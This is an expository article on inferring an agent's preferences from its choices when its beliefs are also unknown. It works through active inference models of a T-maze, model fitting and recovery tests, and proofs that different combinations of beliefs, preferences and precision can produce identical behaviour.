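# Inferring an Agent's Preferences from Its Behavior When Its Beliefs Are Also Unknown

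## How an active inference agent turns beliefs and preferences into choices

People, animals and machines act on both what they want and what they believe. Preference inference means working out what an agent wants from how it acts. This is fairly easy when the observer knows the agent's beliefs. For example, a diner who orders the fish, knowing that the kitchen also has lamb, probably likes fish better. It is much harder when the beliefs are also unknown, since the diner may have ordered fish only because they heard that the lamb had run out. Economists, psychologists and machine learning researchers have all run into this problem.

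Active inference offers one precise setting for inferring preferences when beliefs are also unknown. Karl Friston and his colleagues developed this framework in theoretical neuroscience, and it treats both perception and action as probabilistic inference. An active inference model represents an agent's beliefs about the world separately from the outcomes it prefers, and includes a parameter for how consistently the agent acts on both. Researchers use these models to predict choices from beliefs and preferences, and also to estimate beliefs and preferences from observed choices. Those estimates depend on every detail of how the model generates choices.

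### A maze with a cue

A small task from *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry* (Schwartenbeck and Friston, 2016) shows all the parts of this process. A subject starts in the middle of a T-shaped maze. One of the two upper arms holds a reward, but the subject does not know which, and cannot leave an upper arm after entering it. The lower arm holds only a cue that indicates the correct side. The subject has two moves, enough to read the cue and then choose an upper arm.

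The agent has a generative model of this maze, which is its probabilistic account of how the maze works and how its actions affect what happens there. The model may be wrong, but the agent acts on it anyway. It has eight hidden states, one for each combination of the agent's four possible locations and the reward's two possible sides. The states are called "hidden" because the agent sees only outcomes. There are seven possible outcomes: the middle, the cue pointing left, the cue pointing right, and each of the two upper arms with or without a reward. The agent's beliefs about the world have three parts.

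- A holds the probability of each outcome in each state. Here it records how far the agent trusts the cue, and how often it thinks the correct arm pays out.
- B holds the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. In the maze a move always succeeds, except that nothing gets the agent out of an upper arm, and no move shifts the reward.
- D holds the probabilities of the starting state. An agent with no hunch gives left and right one half each.

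van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, work through a similar maze in which the cue is always right and the correct arm pays out 98% of the time. The examples below use those two values for A.

The agent's prior preferences, C, are a probability distribution over outcomes in which a higher probability means that the agent wants the outcome more. Modelers usually set the logarithm of this distribution. Schwartenbeck and Friston set it to +4 for a reward, −4 for an upper arm without a reward, and 0 for everything else. This makes a reward e⁴, or about 55, times as probable under C as a neutral outcome. Scaling the seven probabilities to add up to one gives each of the two rewarded outcomes about 0.49, each neutral outcome about 0.009, and each unrewarded arm less than 0.0002.

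The last parameter is precision, γ, which sets how consistently the agent picks the better-scoring plan. Poschl (2026), in *Active inference with reusable state-dependent value profiles*, separates beliefs from values in the same way, treating A, B and D as beliefs about the world and including C and γ among the parameters of value. Poschl calls this division a modeling choice that is open to other readings.

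### Scoring a plan

A plan is a sequence of actions. (The active inference literature calls it a "policy", a word that in reinforcement learning means a rule for what to do in each state.) To assess a plan, the agent starts from what it currently believes about the hidden state, uses B to predict the states that the plan would lead to, and uses A to predict what it would then observe. It then gives the plan a score, the expected free energy G, where lower is better. For a single action a, with q for the agent's predictions, o for outcomes and s for states, the definition is

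G(a) = KL[ q(o|a) ‖ C(o) ] + E[ H( p(o|s) ) ]

The first term is the risk. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. So risk is large when the agent expects outcomes unlike the ones it prefers. The second term is the ambiguity. H is entropy, the uncertainty in a distribution, and E is an average over the states the agent expects to reach. Ambiguity is large when the outcome would be hard to predict even for someone who knew the state.

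If the agent goes to the cue on its first move in the maze, it expects to see "left" or "right" with equal probability, and both are neutral. The risk is 4.03, and the ambiguity is zero because the cue always matches the true side. If the agent goes straight to the left arm, it expects a reward or no reward with equal probability, and the risk is again 4.03. But an arm gives the promised outcome only 98% of the time, which adds an ambiguity of 0.10. The cue's score of 4.03 is therefore slightly better than each arm's 4.13.

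It is not obvious from this form of the score why an agent should go and look at a cue at all. A rearrangement makes the reason visible. Risk can be split into two pieces, the average of −ln C(o) and minus the entropy of the predicted outcomes, and grouping that entropy with the ambiguity gives

−G(a) = E[ ln C(o) ] + ( H[ q(o|a) ] − E[ H( p(o|s) ) ] )

−G(a) = expected log preference + information gain

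The bracket is the agent's total uncertainty about what it will observe, minus the part that would remain if it knew the hidden state. The difference is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the state, which is what an observation can remove. It equals the average amount by which the agent expects the observation to shift its beliefs about the state. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, identify it with the expected value of sample information, a quantity from statistics, for an agent whose beliefs are scored for accuracy with a logarithmic rule.

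On the first move, the expected log preference is zero for the cue. It is also zero for an arm, where +4 and −4 are equally likely. Reading the cue settles a fifty-fifty question, so its information gain is ln 2, or 0.69. An arm also reveals which side was right, but slightly less reliably, so its gain is 0.60. The difference is 0.10, as before.

### From scores to choices

The agent does not simply take the best plan. It chooses with probabilities that follow the softmax rule: the probability of an action is proportional to exp(−γG). For any two actions a and b this means

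ln [ P(a) / P(b) ] = γ × ( G(b) − G(a) )

The log odds are the difference in scores multiplied by precision. At γ = 0 the agent chooses at random. As γ grows, even small differences in score come to decide the matter. These are the probabilities for the first move in the maze, scoring each option one step ahead:

| First move | Expected log preference | Information gain | Probability, γ = 1 | Probability, γ = 10 |
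|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the middle | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | under 0.001 |
| Go to the cue | 0 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Enter the left arm | 0 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Enter the right arm | 0 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Sweeney and colleagues justify the softmax form by deriving it as the best available compromise between achieving a low expected G and staying close to the agent's habits, with γ setting the relative weight of the two. If the habits are not uniform, they enter as a further factor, which many papers write as E, and shift the log odds toward whatever the agent usually does. In Schwartenbeck and Friston's version, the agent revises its own precision as the task goes on. In some other schemes, it always takes the most probable action instead of drawing one at random.

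Changing either the agent's beliefs or its preferences changes its choice. If the agent believes that the cue is no better than a coin toss, it expects to learn nothing in the lower arm. The cue's score then falls to zero and the two upper arms score higher, however reliable the cue really is. If instead the agent's beliefs stay the same but it hardly minds an empty arm, so that its log preference there is −1 rather than −4, the expected log preference of entering an arm rises to 1.5. At γ = 1, the agent is then about four times as likely to enter a given arm as to visit the cue.

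So far the agent has looked only one move ahead, and it chose the cue by a very small margin, even though reading the cue is plainly sensible in this task. The margin is small because standard active inference compares fixed sequences of moves, such as "cue, then right arm", and does not allow for the agent going right only if the cue points right. From the starting position, a fixed trip to the right arm is a gamble whether or not the agent visits the cue first, so with these preferences every two-move plan has an expected log preference of zero. Only the information term makes the agent favor the cue. After reading the cue, it plans again and picks the correct arm.

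A recursive variant called sophisticated inference scores each action on the assumption that the agent will choose well afterward, given whatever it sees. The score for visiting the cue now includes the likely reward that follows. It rises to about 4.5, against about 0.7 for walking straight into an arm, and at γ = 1 the odds of choosing the cue over a given arm rise from 1.1:1 to nearly 50:1. In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) proved more generally that when preferences concentrate entirely on the most rewarding states, the standard scheme is guaranteed to maximize reward only when planning a single step ahead, while the recursive scheme is guaranteed to do so over any finite number of steps. The depth and style of planning are therefore additional assumptions, since the same A, B, C, D and γ can predict either near indifference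 to the cue or a strong tendency to visit it.

### Log preference as utility

In the rearranged score, ln C(o) plays the role of utility in economics. The agent averages it over the outcomes it expects and favors actions for which the average is high. As with utility, the zero point is arbitrary, because adding the same constant to every log preference adds that constant to every action's −G, and the softmax rule depends only on differences between these scores. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, therefore treat log preferences as defined only up to an additive constant, so the values +4, 0 and −4 describe the same agent as 8, 4 and 0.

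The resemblance becomes an identity once the agent has nothing left to find out. Suppose it has read the cue, and the cue pointed right. It now knows the state, and since moves in the maze always succeed, it also knows which state each action will produce. No observation could change its mind, so the information gain is zero for every option. What remains is the expected log preference: 0.98 × 4 − 0.02 × 4 = 3.84 for the right arm and −3.84 for the left. The log odds of going right are

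γ × (2 × 0.98 − 1) × (4 − (−4)) = 7.68 γ

This is ordinary expected utility with softmax noise. The agent's odds of choosing the right arm are about 2,200 to 1 at γ = 1 and about 7 to 1 at γ = 0.25. The formula multiplies together a precision, a belief (how reliably the correct arm pays out) and a preference (how much better a reward is than an empty arm).

The condition for this reduction is stricter than it may sound. The agent has to foresee the state that its action will lead to, and knowing its present state is not enough if actions have uncertain results. The point matters most in models that place preferences on states instead of outcomes. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, describe both kinds. If the agent can see states directly, the version with preferences over states has

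−G(a) = E[ ln C(s) ] + H[ q(s|a) ]

and the second term, the entropy of the states the agent expects, does not go away just because the agent knows where it stands. Imagine one action that leads for certain to a pleasant state, and another that leads with equal chances to either of two states exactly as pleasant. An expected-utility maximizer is indifferent between them. This agent adds ln 2 to the score of the second, and at γ = 1 takes it two times out of three. Da Costa and colleagues describe the tendency as keeping options open, and show that it shrinks to a tie-breaker when preferences become extremely sharp. Anyone interpreting a fitted C should check which version the software used. According to *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020), the standard routine in SPM, a widely used package for brain imaging and behavioral modeling, computed risk over outcomes at that time,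 though the mathematics allows either.

Reinforcement learning and control theory use different terms for the same kind of task. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for the starting state, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent aims to maximize the expected total. If the agent receives only partial evidence about the state, as in the maze before it reads the cue, the process is partially observable.

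Translating between rewards and preferences is mostly straightforward. Da Costa and colleagues turn a reward function R into preferences by making C(s) proportional to exp(βR(s)), so that the log preference is the reward times a constant β, plus another constant that makes no difference. Torresan and colleagues explain that researchers who want to keep preferences on outcomes can instead treat the reward as one of the agent's observations. Sajid and colleagues accept that a reward function can be read as a log preference, and vice versa, but warn that the two kinds of agent may still behave differently. A reward maximizer tries to spend all its time in the best state, whereas an agent that minimizes risk tries to match its preferred distribution and so spends some time in the second-best state too.

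### What an observer has to work with

An experimenter watching someone in the maze sees what the cue showed, what each arm delivered and which moves the person made. The experimenter has to infer how much the person trusts the cue, whether they have a hunch about the two sides, how much a reward matters to them and how consistently they act on these beliefs and preferences. This requires a model of the person that includes the person's own model of the maze. Schwartenbeck and Friston call this a meta-Bayesian problem because the experimenter is forming beliefs about someone else's beliefs, and they warn that such inverse problems are usually ill posed and can have many solutions. For example, a person who walks past the cue and into the left arm may distrust the cue, may have felt sure of the left from the start, may not much mind losing, or may have chosen at random.

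## How the model is fitted to a person's choices

Fitting an active inference model to a person's choices, also called model inversion, means searching for the parameter values that make the recorded choices most probable. This is possible because the model gives a probability for every choice once its parameters have values.

### One model inside another

The general form of the method comes from *Observing the Observer (I)* (Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues, 2010). People in an experiment draw inferences from what they see, so the experimenter needs two models. The perceptual model is the person's own account of what causes the things they observe. The response model is the experimenter's account of how the resulting beliefs lead to recorded responses. It contains the perceptual model, which makes the problem meta-Bayesian.

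Their toy example has one unknown belief and one unknown preference. A person must estimate the average of a noisy signal from as few samples as possible. They expect the average to be near zero, with confidence λ, and they want to minimize the squared error of their estimate plus a penalty c for each sample. If the noise has a variance of one, the best number of samples is 1/√c − λ. Someone who stops early may therefore be confident or may dislike sampling. Their final estimate helps to distinguish the two, because confidence pulls it away from the average of the samples and toward zero. This pull is easier to detect when the signal is large, and Daunizeau and colleagues find that stronger signals leave the experimenter less uncertain about both parameters. In a companion paper, *Observing the Observer (II)* (2010), they apply the method to reaction times.

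Schwartenbeck and Friston apply the scheme to active inference. The subject's model uses cues and rewards as data, and the experimenter's model uses the subject's choices. If everyone reasons in the same approximately Bayesian way, people can differ only in their prior beliefs, which here include their preferences.

### From choices to a likelihood

Suppose someone plays ten trials of the maze described above. They visit the cue every time, then enter the arm it indicates on nine trials and the opposite arm on one. The researcher sets A, B and D to match the real maze, keeps the log preferences at +4, 0 and −4, and wants to estimate precision.

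For any candidate value of γ, the researcher scores the four possible first moves and notes the probability of the one the person made. The researcher then updates the model's beliefs with the outcome the person saw, say "right", and does the same for the second move. This continues for all twenty moves, always following the person's path rather than moves generated by the model. Multiplying the twenty probabilities gives the likelihood of that γ. Researchers usually add logarithms instead, because the product of many probabilities is tiny.

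| γ | Goes to the cue | Then enters the indicated arm | Then enters the opposite arm | Log-likelihood of all ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −21.7 |
| 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.006 | −19.1 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.0004 | −20.1 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.999 | 0.0000002 | −26.0 |

The best-fitting value of the precision γ is about 0.65. The choices in the nine sensible trials are all more probable at a higher precision, but at γ = 2 the one wrong turn has a probability of about one in five million. A single mistake can dominate the estimate whenever the model has no other explanation for it.

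The calculation is simple here because what the agent has seen fully determines its beliefs. It gets harder when perception is noisy, because the researcher has to average over everything the person might have perceived. Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, derived a formula for this average in a task where people judge which of two patterns has the higher contrast. Evaluating the formula was about 800 times faster than simulating the agent's perceptions.

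### Priors, shrinkage and covariance

The researcher next combines the likelihood with a prior over the parameters. This prior expresses the researcher's expectations about people, and has nothing to do with the subject's own beliefs about the maze. With Θ for the parameters, y for the choices and m for the model, Bayes' rule gives

P(Θ | y, m) = P(y | Θ, m) × P(Θ | m) / P(y | m)

In Schwartenbeck and Friston's software, each free parameter is the logarithm of a scaling factor, so zero leaves the modeler's starting value unchanged. Their priors have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/16, which puts about 95% of the probability between 0.61 and 1.63 times the starting value, though they describe these priors as fairly uninformative. A prior like this, centered on γ = 1, moves the best estimate in the ten-trial example from 0.65 to 0.85. With a hundred trials in the same proportions, the estimate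 with this prior would be 0.69.

Shrinkage is the pull of an estimate toward the prior mean. It keeps a few odd choices from producing an extreme estimate. It also makes people with little data look more alike than they are, and closer to the prior mean the modeler picked.

Some researchers report only the peak of the posterior, and others draw many samples from it to show its whole shape. The SPM software finds the peak and uses the curvature there to approximate the posterior as a bell curve, which gives a variance for each parameter and a covariance for each pair. A large covariance can mean that the data don't determine the two parameters separately. In the maze, for example, the log odds after reading the cue are proportional to γ times the gap between the log preferences for a reward and an empty arm. Doubling the gap and halving γ leaves these odds unchanged, so a fit to second moves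 alone could determine only the product of the two.

First moves help to separate preferences from precision (γ). If the log preferences for winning and losing are equal and opposite, they cancel on a blind first move. Under the one-step scoring used here, the odds of visiting the cue rather than staying put are then 2^γ, whatever the size of the gap between the two preferences. Schwartenbeck and Friston consider preferences and precision distinct enough to estimate fairly efficiently, but advise checking their covariance after fitting. Daunizeau and colleagues point out that an experimenter can look for such dependencies before collecting data, and can change the design if two parameters have similar effects.

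### Comparing models and groups

Researchers often have several candidate models. The agent might revise its precision from trial to trial in one model and hold it constant in another, or a model might scale wins and losses separately. Researchers usually compare models by their evidence, P(y | m), which is the likelihood averaged over the prior. A flexible model spreads its prior over many patterns of behavior, most of which did not occur, so the average already penalizes complexity.

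Computing the evidence exactly is rarely feasible, so SPM uses a lower bound on its logarithm, the (negative) variational free energy. Many other researchers fit by maximum likelihood, with no prior, and subtract a fixed penalty per parameter. With 300 trials, an extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by 1 to offset its penalty under the Akaike information criterion (AIC), and by almost 3 under the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), so the two criteria can rank different models best on the same data.

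For a group analysis, the researcher models each person's parameter as the sum of a group average, an effect of belonging to one group or the other, and individual variation. The hierarchical version, called empirical Bayes, uses both each person's estimate and its uncertainty. The group results can then serve as better-informed priors for the individuals.

### Sixteen simulated subjects

Schwartenbeck and Friston demonstrate the whole procedure on simulated data. Their first simulated subject plays 128 trials of the maze with the same log preferences as in the ten-trial example, and the reward is placed randomly on the left or right. The agent's estimate of its own precision starts from a prior with shape and rate parameters of 2, so its expected precision is 1. The rate parameter, β, is the "hyperprior" on precision, and a higher β means the agent expects to act less consistently. The fit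 has two free parameters, β and the scale of the preferences. The fit converges by the thirteenth iteration, with both estimates somewhat closer to the prior mean than the true values are.

The next simulation had two groups of eight subjects, standing in for patients and healthy controls. The groups differed by one-quarter in the precision hyperprior, and individuals varied around their group's value with a standard deviation of 0.135. Fitting each subject separately gave clearly different estimates for the two groups (t = 6.627, p < 0.001), and the hierarchical analysis correctly estimated the difference at about one-quarter. A further test left out one subject at a time and predicted that subject's group from the fitted β, again with high accuracy.

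The hierarchical analysis can also provide evidence that groups do not differ, which a nonsignificant t-test cannot. In a repeat of the simulation with identical groups, the model with no group effects received a posterior probability of about 0.7, and the models with a group difference received less than 0.1.

These are favorable conditions. The groups lay almost two standard deviations apart, and the authors acknowledge that they deliberately made the effect large. They also fitted the same model that had generated the choices.

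The example also allows subjects to differ only in their preferences and precision. Schwartenbeck and Friston write that A and B can specify nearly every experimental task, while C characterizes the subject. In practice, the modeler copies the real cue reliability and payout rates into A and the real effects of moving into B, then assumes that every subject believes them. If some patients distrusted the cue, the model would have no parameter for that distrust, so their unusual choices would have to appear as weaker preferences or lower precision. The mathematics doesn't require fixing these beliefs, since the same procedure can estimate any prior belief, and some later studies do leave beliefs about the world free to vary.

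### Software

The SPM package for Matlab has a routine for each stage: spm_MDP_VB simulates an agent, spm_dcm_mdp fits one person's choices, spm_dcm_peb does the group analysis and spm_dcm_loo does the leave-one-out test. A demonstration script, DEM_demo_MDP_fit, runs the maze example from start to finish. In Python, *pymdp* (Heins, Millidge and colleagues, 2022) provides an Agent class with functions for inferring states, choosing plans and learning. To fit such an agent, a researcher can feed it the recorded observations and collect the probabilities it assigns to the recorded actions. Nehrer and colleagues wrote ActiveInference.jl, a Julia library for both simulation and parameter estimation. Newcomers often start with a step-by-step tutorial by Smith, Friston and Whyte (2022), which covers perception, learning and decision-making in active inference models and how to apply the models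 to empirical data.

### Testing whether a fit can be trusted

Optimization software returns a number for every parameter, even when the choices contain no information about it. Researchers therefore run two tests on simulated data. In parameter recovery, they choose true parameter values, simulate choices from them, fit the model to those choices and compare the estimates with the true values. In model recovery, they simulate data from each candidate model, fit all the candidates to each data set and count how often they select the model that generated the data. Tests published in 2025 and 2026 gave mixed results.

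In *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task*, Garrido-Pérez, Lemoine and colleagues (2025) tested an active inference model of a widely used gambling task. The player first picks one of two options, each of which usually leads to a different second stage. The player then picks between two more options, whose chances of paying out drift over time. The model's free parameters include a preference for reward, an initial belief about how often options pay, a learning rate and a separate precision for each stage. The researchers simulated 23 data sets, fitted the model to each from 35 random starting points, and correlated the true parameter values with the recovered ones.

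They then did the same for a version of the model that also predicts response times. It adds a drift-diffusion process, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold for one option. Evidence builds faster when the expected free energies of the two options are further apart. Response times therefore add information about how much better one option scored than the other, since choices mostly indicate only which scored better. In this version, a "drift scale" takes the place of precision.

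| Parameter | Correlation, choices only | Correlation, choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for reward | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Initial belief about payouts | 0.28 | 0.93 |
| Learning rate | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Strength of habit | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Decay of beliefs about untried options | 0.91 | over 0.99 |
| Precision (or drift scale), first stage | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Precision (or drift scale), second stage | 0.38 | 0.73 |

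Only the decay parameter could be recovered reliably from choices alone. The estimates of both precisions and of the initial belief had correlations with the true values that were not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the preference for reward was recovered only moderately well. A researcher who used this model to compare two people's precisions from their choices would mostly be comparing noise. Adding response times greatly improved the parameter estimates but did little to identify the right model. There were four variants with different learning rules, and data from the fullest variant often looked as if they came from a simpler one.

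Poschl tested a model in which the agent has two "value profiles", each a set of preferences, action biases and precision, and blends them according to which situation it believes it is in. The simulated agent chooses between two arms and can also ask for a hint. In the volatile situation the better arm changes every ten trials, and in the stable one it stays the same. A, B and D are fixed. Model recovery went well for the profile model, which had an AIC of 72.8 on its own simulated data, compared with 161.7 and 180.7 for two simpler models (lower is better). It went less well for the simpler model whose precision depends on the agent's uncertainty, which fit its own simulated data worse than a constant-precision model did.

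The fit recovered individual parameters less accurately than Poschl's summary suggests. The true precisions were 2.0 in the volatile profile and 4.0 in the stable one. In the run that Poschl reports in detail, the fit returned 5.0 for both in all five rounds of cross-validation. The search covered only 1.0, 2.5 and 5.0, so both estimates were at the upper limit, although the pair 2.5 and 5.0 was available and closer to the true values. Agreement among the five rounds is weak evidence of reliability, because any two rounds shared three-quarters of their training data.

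The agent's bias toward asking for hints started at 3.0 in the volatile profile and 0.5 in the stable one, and the search could only multiply both values by a common factor. The fitted bias therefore had to be six times as strong in the volatile profile. Poschl concludes from this difference that the agent adapts mainly through its bias. The simulated agent did change its precision between situations, but the fit did not detect this change.

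Ostwald and colleagues tested simpler agents that do not use active inference, but did so more thoroughly, simulating about 60 data sets at each point on a grid of true values. One agent learns which of two buttons gives a reward more often by moving its estimate a fixed fraction of the way, called the learning rate, toward each new result. The learning rate could be recovered when it was between 0.1 and 0.3 and the agent's actions were not too noisy. When the true rate was above 0.5, the estimates hardly changed with it and depended mainly on the amount of noise. When noise was very high, model comparison favored a model that chooses at random, even though a learning agent had produced the data. Averaging recovery over all settings would have hidden this pattern, so a useful test has to cover the range in which real people's estimates fall.

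### Recovery when the fixed beliefs are wrong

All of these tests generate data from the assumed models. If a model fixes A at the task's true reliability, every simulated subject believes in that reliability, so the test cannot show what happens when a real subject believes something else. Suppose a person in the maze thinks the correct arm pays out 75% of the time, when it actually pays out 98% of the time. After reading the cue, their log odds of choosing the indicated arm over the other are 4γ instead of 7.68γ. A researcher who fixes the belief at 98% and the preferences at ±4 will estimate the person's precision at about half its true value. The recovery test will still have succeeded, and collecting more trials will make the wrong estimate look more certain without correcting it.

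Real choices can sometimes expose the mistake. Someone who thinks the arms are unreliable also expects to learn less by entering one blindly (an information gain of 0.13 instead of 0.60), so on the first move they should favor the cue over the arms more strongly than the fitted model predicts. But this works only if the task includes a choice for which the two explanations predict different behavior. Ostwald and colleagues describe a two-button task with no such choice. An agent that updates a full probability distribution by Bayes' rule makes exactly the same decisions in this task as one that keeps a single running estimate and adjusts it by one-third after the first result, one-quarter after the second, and so on, so no number of button presses could show which method a person was using.

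## Why different beliefs and preferences can produce the same choices

Consider someone choosing between two buttons, a and b. Each button brings either a good outcome or a bad one. The person already knows the hidden state, so only the expected log preference matters, as in the maze after the agent has read the cue. If the person thinks that a brings the good outcome with probability p(a), the expected log preference of a is

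p(a) × ln C(good) + (1 − p(a)) × ln C(bad)

Subtracting the same expression for b, and multiplying by precision as the softmax rule requires, gives

log odds of a over b = γ × [ p(a) − p(b) ] × [ ln C(good) − ln C(bad) ]

This is the general form of the product found in the maze. After a million presses, an observer would know the log odds almost exactly, but that one number would not be enough to work out the three unknown ones.

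### Three agents who choose alike

Ada thinks that pressing button a raises the chance of the good outcome by 0.5, and her log preferences for the two outcomes differ by 2. Ben thinks the button raises the chance by 0.25, but his log preferences differ by 4. Cal has Ben's belief and Ada's preferences, but acts on them with twice the precision of the other two. The product of the change in probability, the preference gap and the precision is 1 for all three, so each presses a 73% of the time.

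| | Precision (γ) | Believed difference | Preference gap | Presses a | Presses a after learning that the difference is 0.9 | Picks the informative cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 73% | 86% | 67% |
| Ben | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 73% | 97% | 67% |
| Cal | 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 73% | 97% | 80% |

Ada and Ben illustrate two belief–preference splits, or ways of dividing the explanation of a behavior between what the agent believes and what it wants. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) gives the standard vocabulary for such cases. Two sets of parameter values are observationally equivalent if they predict the same choice probabilities in every situation the data cover. A model is identified if no two different sets are equivalent, so the two-button model is not identified, however many presses the observer records.

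The choices do exclude a few explanations. None of the three factors can be zero, because then the agent would press each button half the time. And since two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, γ times the preference gap must be at least 1 in size. But the preference could still go in either direction. A fourth agent could believe that pressing a makes the good outcome less likely by 0.25 and prefer the outcome that the experimenter calls bad, with a gap of −4. That agent would also press a 73% of the time.

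### What a lesson and a cue can separate

Suppose the experimenter now teaches all three agents that the true difference between the buttons is 0.9, and they believe it. Their log odds become 1.8 for Ada and 3.6 for Ben and Cal, which gives the percentages in the sixth column. The observer can now divide these log odds by 0.9 to get γ times the preference gap, which is 2 for Ada and 4 for Ben and Cal. Dividing the original log odds of 1 by these numbers gives what each agent believed the difference was before the lesson.

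This calculation assumes that the agents fully accepted the lesson and that it changed only the belief. If Ben had doubts and moved his belief only to 0.45, his log odds would be 1.8, and his choices would look exactly like Ada's.

Some changes to the task would not have separated the three agents. Suppose the experimenter had instead announced that a coin toss would decide whether to ignore the agent's choice. That halves each agent's believed difference, whatever it was, so all three would press a 62% of the time. An observer could have predicted this without knowing any of the three factors. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) cites general results showing that choices can determine how an agent would respond to certain changes even when they do not determine its preferences and beliefs.

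Ben and Cal still behave identically in every gamble between these two outcomes, no matter what the experimenter teaches them. To separate them, the experimenter needs a choice that, like the first move in the maze, depends on precision but not on the preference gap. The experimenter could offer two cues that lead to equally neutral outcomes, where one answers a fifty-fifty question and the other always shows the same symbol. The odds of picking the informative cue are again 2^γ, so Ben picks it 67% of the time and Cal 80%. The answer should not help the agent get the good outcome. Otherwise, an agent that plans recursively would also value the answer for the reward it leads to, and the preference gap would again affect the choice.

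The cue works only because active inference adds information gain to log preference at a fixed one-to-one rate. Real people may be more or less curious than that. If a modeler allows for this by multiplying information gain by a weight w, the log odds of picking the informative cue become γ × w × ln 2. With a weight of one-half, Cal picks it 67% of the time, as Ben does with a weight of one.

Observing more choices cannot then distinguish them. Doubling the precision γ while halving both w and every log preference leaves every choice probability unchanged, so γ only sets the unit for preferences and curiosity. Modelers who fix w at 1 choose that unit by assumption. If they estimate w, they have to fix something else, such as γ.

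The same problem arises outside active inference. Sweeney and colleagues describe a general formula that also covers soft reinforcement learning, rate-distortion theory and several other frameworks. The probability of an option is proportional to p₀ × exp(−γL), where p₀ is a baseline probability, γ is precision and L is the option's loss. Precision and loss appear only as a product, so choices alone can't separate them. The baseline adds another possible explanation, because an agent with no preference would press button a 73% of the time if that were its habit. Swapping the buttons' positions would expose a habit of pressing on one side, but would not separate precision from loss.

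### Products inside the product

Each of the three factors may have several parts. In *A formal model of interpersonal inference* (2014), preferences are a softmax function of objective returns with its own precision β, so the gap in log preference is β times the difference in returns. Even if the experimenter knows exactly how much money is at stake, β and γ still multiply each other.

Beliefs can trade off against each other in the same way. In the T-maze described earlier, suppose a person thinks the cue is right with probability r, and that the correct arm pays out with probability p and the other arm with probability 1 − p. After reading the cue, the person expects the indicated arm to be better than the other by (2r − 1) × (2p − 1). This difference is 0.5 for someone who trusts the cue completely but expects the correct arm to pay out 75% of the time. It is also 0.5 for someone who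 thinks the cue is right 75% of the time and expects the correct arm always to pay out. The information gain is the same for both arms and cancels, so the two people make the same second moves.

Their first moves differ, though. The person who trusts the cue expects 0.69 of information from it and 0.13 from entering an arm. These numbers are reversed for the person who doubts the cue. An experimenter who fitted only the second moves could not tell that the two people disagree about the maze.

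### Any world model fits the behavior

In longer tasks, an agent's actions also affect which choices it will face later. If the agent may have any preferences over actions, every possible belief about how the world works is compatible with its behavior, even though the observer has more behavior to explain.

The proof concerns an agent that observes states directly and plans ahead with softmax choices. This is the standard agent in modern inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the field that infers reward functions from behavior. Let R(s,a) be the reward for action a in state s, let P(s′|s,a) be the probability the agent gives to each next state, and let δ, between 0 and 1, be the discount factor, the weight on the next step's value relative to the present one. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the agent with three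 equations, here with precision absorbed into the units of reward:

π(a|s) = exp( Q(s,a) − V(s) )

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + δ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σ exp( Q(s,a) )

The first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. Q is the value of taking an action and then continuing as usual, V is the value of being in a state, and π is the probability of each action, which the observer sees.

Now take any other world model P′, however absurd, and define a new reward

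R′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − δ Σ P′(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The old Q and V also solve the equations for an agent that believes P′ and wants R′. When P′ and R′ are substituted into the equation for Q, the two sums cancel, leaving the old Q. The equation for V contains neither the reward nor the world model, so the old V still satisfies it.

They are also the only solution if the rewards are bounded. Kang (2026) shows in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that, in this case, applying the equations to any two candidate solutions shrinks the distance between them to at most δ times what it was. Applying the equations to a solution leaves it unchanged, so two different solutions would stay the same distance apart, which contradicts this result. The new agent therefore has the same Q, V and choice probabilities as the old one.

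Kang uses the same rearrangement to recover an agent's reward when the world model is known. The proof above only adds that the step works equally well with a false world model. (Even with the right one, choices leave some ambiguity in the reward.)

The discount factor can change too. Setting it to zero gives R′ = Q, the reward of an agent that never looks ahead and whose immediate reward for each action equals the total value the original agent expected from it. Magnac and Thesmar credit the economist Charles Manski with showing that every forward-looking model of this kind has a shortsighted equivalent.

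An example shows how different the equivalent agents can be. A student either studies or rests, then gets a good job, worth 10, or a bad one, worth 0. The discount factor is 0.9, and the chance of a good job after resting is 0.3. The student studies 62% of the time, which corresponds to log odds of 0.5. Here are three explanations.

| Believed chance of a good job after studying | Reward for studying itself (resting = 0) | Studies now | Would study if a good job were guaranteed |
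|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −4 | 62% | 91% |
| 0.3 | +0.5 | 62% | 99.9% |
| 1.0 | −5.8 | 62% | 62% |

In the top row, the student dislikes studying but expects it to help. In the middle row, the student mildly enjoys studying but thinks it makes no difference to the job. In the bottom row, the student is already certain that studying leads to a good job, but dislikes the work so much that the decision is still close. Convincing each student that studying guarantees a good job (last column) would greatly change the behavior of the first two but would not affect the third. An observer who chose the wrong explanation would therefore match the original choices perfectly but mispredict the effect of the guarantee.

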